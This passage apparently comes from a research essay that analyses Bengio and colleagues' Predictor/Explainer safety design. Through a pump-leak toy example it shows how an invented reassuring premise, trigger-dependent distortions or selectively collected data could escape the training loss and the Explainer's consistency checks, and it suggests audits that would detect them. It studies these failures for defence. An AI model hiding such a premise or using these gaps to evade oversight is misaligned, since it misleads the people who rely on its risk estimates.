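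| Question | Honest | Distorted | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stayed quiet: will there be a leak? | 3.3% | 2.1% | 0.003 |
| Will there be a leak? | 11.6% | 2.7% | 0.083 |
| Will the alarm sound? | 26.0% | 11.2% | 0.084 |
| The alarm sounded: will there be a leak? | 35.2% | 7.9% | 0.298 |
| Is the pump faulty? | 20.0% | 1.5% | 0.347 |
| Did the inspection find the pump sound? | 65.0% | 99.9% | 1.771 |

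The last penalty would be infinite at exactly 100%. The network with one changed bias outputs 78.8% for that question, and its penalty is only 0.051.

The penalty also determines how many outcomes an operator needs to detect the distortion. Each pump gives an average of 0.083 nats of evidence for the honest forecast over the distorted one, so it takes about 55 pumps to favour the honest forecast by 100 to 1 (ln 100 / 0.083). An operator who looks only at pumps whose alarm has sounded needs about 15.

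The effect on the total loss depends on how often training asks each question:

added loss = Σ (share of training questions) × (penalty)

Bengio and colleagues also define their training objective as a weighted average over questions, but they do not specify the loss for each question. If their minimum share for safety-relevant questions is 1% and a tenth of those questions are about leaks, the distorted leak answer adds 0.001 × 0.083 = 0.000083 nats to the average loss.

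Ordinary errors could easily hide an increase that small. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers in Potash's test were off by an average of 0.34 in log-odds. An error of that size on the leak question adds about 0.006 nats. If a network made such errors on every question, they would add about 70 times as much to the total as the distorted leak answer does.

But training corrects individual answers as well as the average. With log loss, each leak question pushes the network's log-odds for a leak up in proportion to p − q, which is 0.089, and each fault question pushes the log-odds for a fault up in proportion to 0.185. In the one-bias network, both pushes raise the same bias, which undoes the premise. Sharing one internal estimate therefore makes a distortion easy to correct as well as easy to create, because every distorted answer that training covers helps to correct it.

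A low enough loss would rule out the distortion altogether. For example, a network whose total loss is less than 0.000083 nats above the honest minimum cannot give the distorted leak answer on one training question in a thousand. This supports Bengio and colleagues' fallback argument that, with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior. In practice, nobody can calculate this excess loss from the training score, because the score also includes the unknown loss of a perfectly honest Predictor.

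A premise can avoid the penalty if it doesn't affect the training questions. It might concern events after the training data ends, or depend on a trigger that appears only in use. The minimum share for safety questions helps, but it applies to the group as a whole. If a million kinds of question split a 1% share equally, each makes up one training question in 100 million.

If the training data is selective, the distorted answer can even have the lower loss. Suppose all the training records come from pumps that passed an inspection, but the records don't mention it. Leaks occur in 2.7% of these cases, so a network that gives the undistorted answer, 11.6%, has a loss 0.053 nats higher than one that answers 2.7%. The network can therefore learn to assume a passed inspection without anyone inventing that premise.

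Bengio and colleagues include the data-collection process in their probability model, so the exact posterior could allow for this kind of selection, though a trained network might not. They exclude data constructed to bring about a particular effect, and they think such data is very unlikely to arise by accident. A dataset that happens to leave out failed pumps seems a much more ordinary problem.

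### Ten thousand errors or one

If one premise causes all 10,000 false judgements in the chatbot example, the probability of making them all depends on how often networks act on that premise, not on the product of 10,000 independent error rates.

The one-bias pump network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose random training errors shift its bias by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. About 0.28% of networks then have a bias at least 2.77 too low, and so understate the leak risk at least as much as the invented inspection does. The fraction stays at 0.28% however many questions depend on the bias. If six answers each went wrong independently at that rate, all six would be wrong in about one network in 2 × 10¹⁵.

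The fraction is even higher among networks with the same loss, which is the comparison Bengio and colleagues use. If only the bias can vary, a network with a given loss has a bias that is either too low or too high, and roughly half of these networks are too reassuring.

A large network has far more ways to reach the same loss, and most of them have nothing to do with the harm. This is the strongest part of the paper's argument, and its appendix works out a version in which errors are equally likely in every direction. With a million dimensions, any one direction then accounts for an average of one millionth of the squared error, whether it changes one answer or 10,000, so a shared premise has no advantage over a change to a single answer.

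Real networks don't distribute their errors so evenly, because many answers depend on the same weights. A small change to a shared estimate moves all of those answers together, so this pattern of errors may be far more common than a random pattern of the same size. The experiments on chaining suggest that language models fall between these two cases, since a false premise usually changes only some of the answers that follow from it. Nobody has measured how common reassuring premises are among networks with the same loss.

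Bengio and colleagues can reply that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but its bound is only as small as the fraction of dangerous Predictors used to calculate it. The theorem would still hold if that fraction were one in ten.

Their better reply is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't push the Predictor to search for a premise that would let harm through. This rules out the deliberate search described above unless a person carries it out, which is misuse and outside their argument. Training also pushes against the premise when the training questions cover its consequences and the data isn't selective.

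Training could still favour the premise by accident. The appendix's measure of this is K_B, the logarithm of the largest factor by which something visible to the training process, such as gradient size, raises the chance that a Predictor is dangerous. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous overall, but one in a thousand among those with a certain gradient pattern, K_B is ln 1,000, or 6.9. The authors suggest testing whether such features predict stand-ins for dangerous behaviour among networks with similar loss. To test this for reassuring premises, researchers could plant ones like the attentive clinician in some networks and compare those networks with clean ones.

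A shortage of computation might be one way that training accidentally favours an invented premise. Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect a shortage to work against hidden goals, as it does against any theory that makes inference take more computation. For large molecules, for example, approximate chemical theories are more practical than the equations of quantum physics because they need far less computation. But some premises reduce the computation needed. Assuming that one column of fields was free of pests, for instance, cut it by a factor of about a thousand. If such a premise barely reduced accuracy on the training questions, the shortage would favour it.

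### What the Explainer would see

The remaining reply is that the Explainer's intermediate statements may expose the premise. The Predictor supplies the probabilities of those statements, so what the check reveals depends on which of the Predictor's answers the premise affects. In the table, the Explainer has proposed "the pump is faulty".

| Answers affected by the premise | Direct leak risk | Leak risk averaged over a possible fault | Gap in log-odds |
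|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.6% | 0 |
| Only the direct answer | 2.7% | 11.6% | −1.54 |
| Only the chance of a fault | 11.6% | 2.7% | +1.54 |
| All of them | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |

The check works well against a premise that affects only some of the answers. When the premise biases the whole Predictor, the Explainer's route produces the same false figure, and the agreement could make people trust that figure more.

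Potash notes that the gap can't exceed the sum of the two estimates' errors. A large gap therefore means at least one estimate is wrong, but both can be wrong even when the gap is zero, as in the last row, where each is off by 1.54. The correlation between gaps and errors ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 across Potash's seven models, so the gap is useful for finding ordinary mistakes. But a premise applied evenly to every answer adds error without adding to the gap.

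The trace would still expose the premise if the Explainer proposed it as a statement. This is more likely because Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer, when a query involves someone's claim, to include the question of whether the claim is true. An ordinary query doesn't trigger this rule, because nobody has claimed that the invented inspection took place. An auditor who suspected the premise could trigger the rule by adding a line in which an unreliable source says the inspection was clean. The honest probability would hardly move from 65%, so an answer near 100% would stand out.

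Without such a prompt, the Explainer may learn to leave the premise out. The 2025 paper suggests training it to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in an answer. For an honest Predictor, the inspection result reduces the uncertainty about a leak by an average of 0.07 nats, so this training would reward the Explainer for stating it. For a Predictor that already treats the clean inspection as certain, the reduction is zero, so training an Explainer on its answers would not reward the one statement that would reveal the premise.

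A separately trained Predictor would make a better check. If it had not learned the premise, it would estimate a 20% chance of a fault, compared with the biased one's 1.5%, a difference of 2.77 in log-odds. But the two would agree if both had learned from records that left out the failed pumps.
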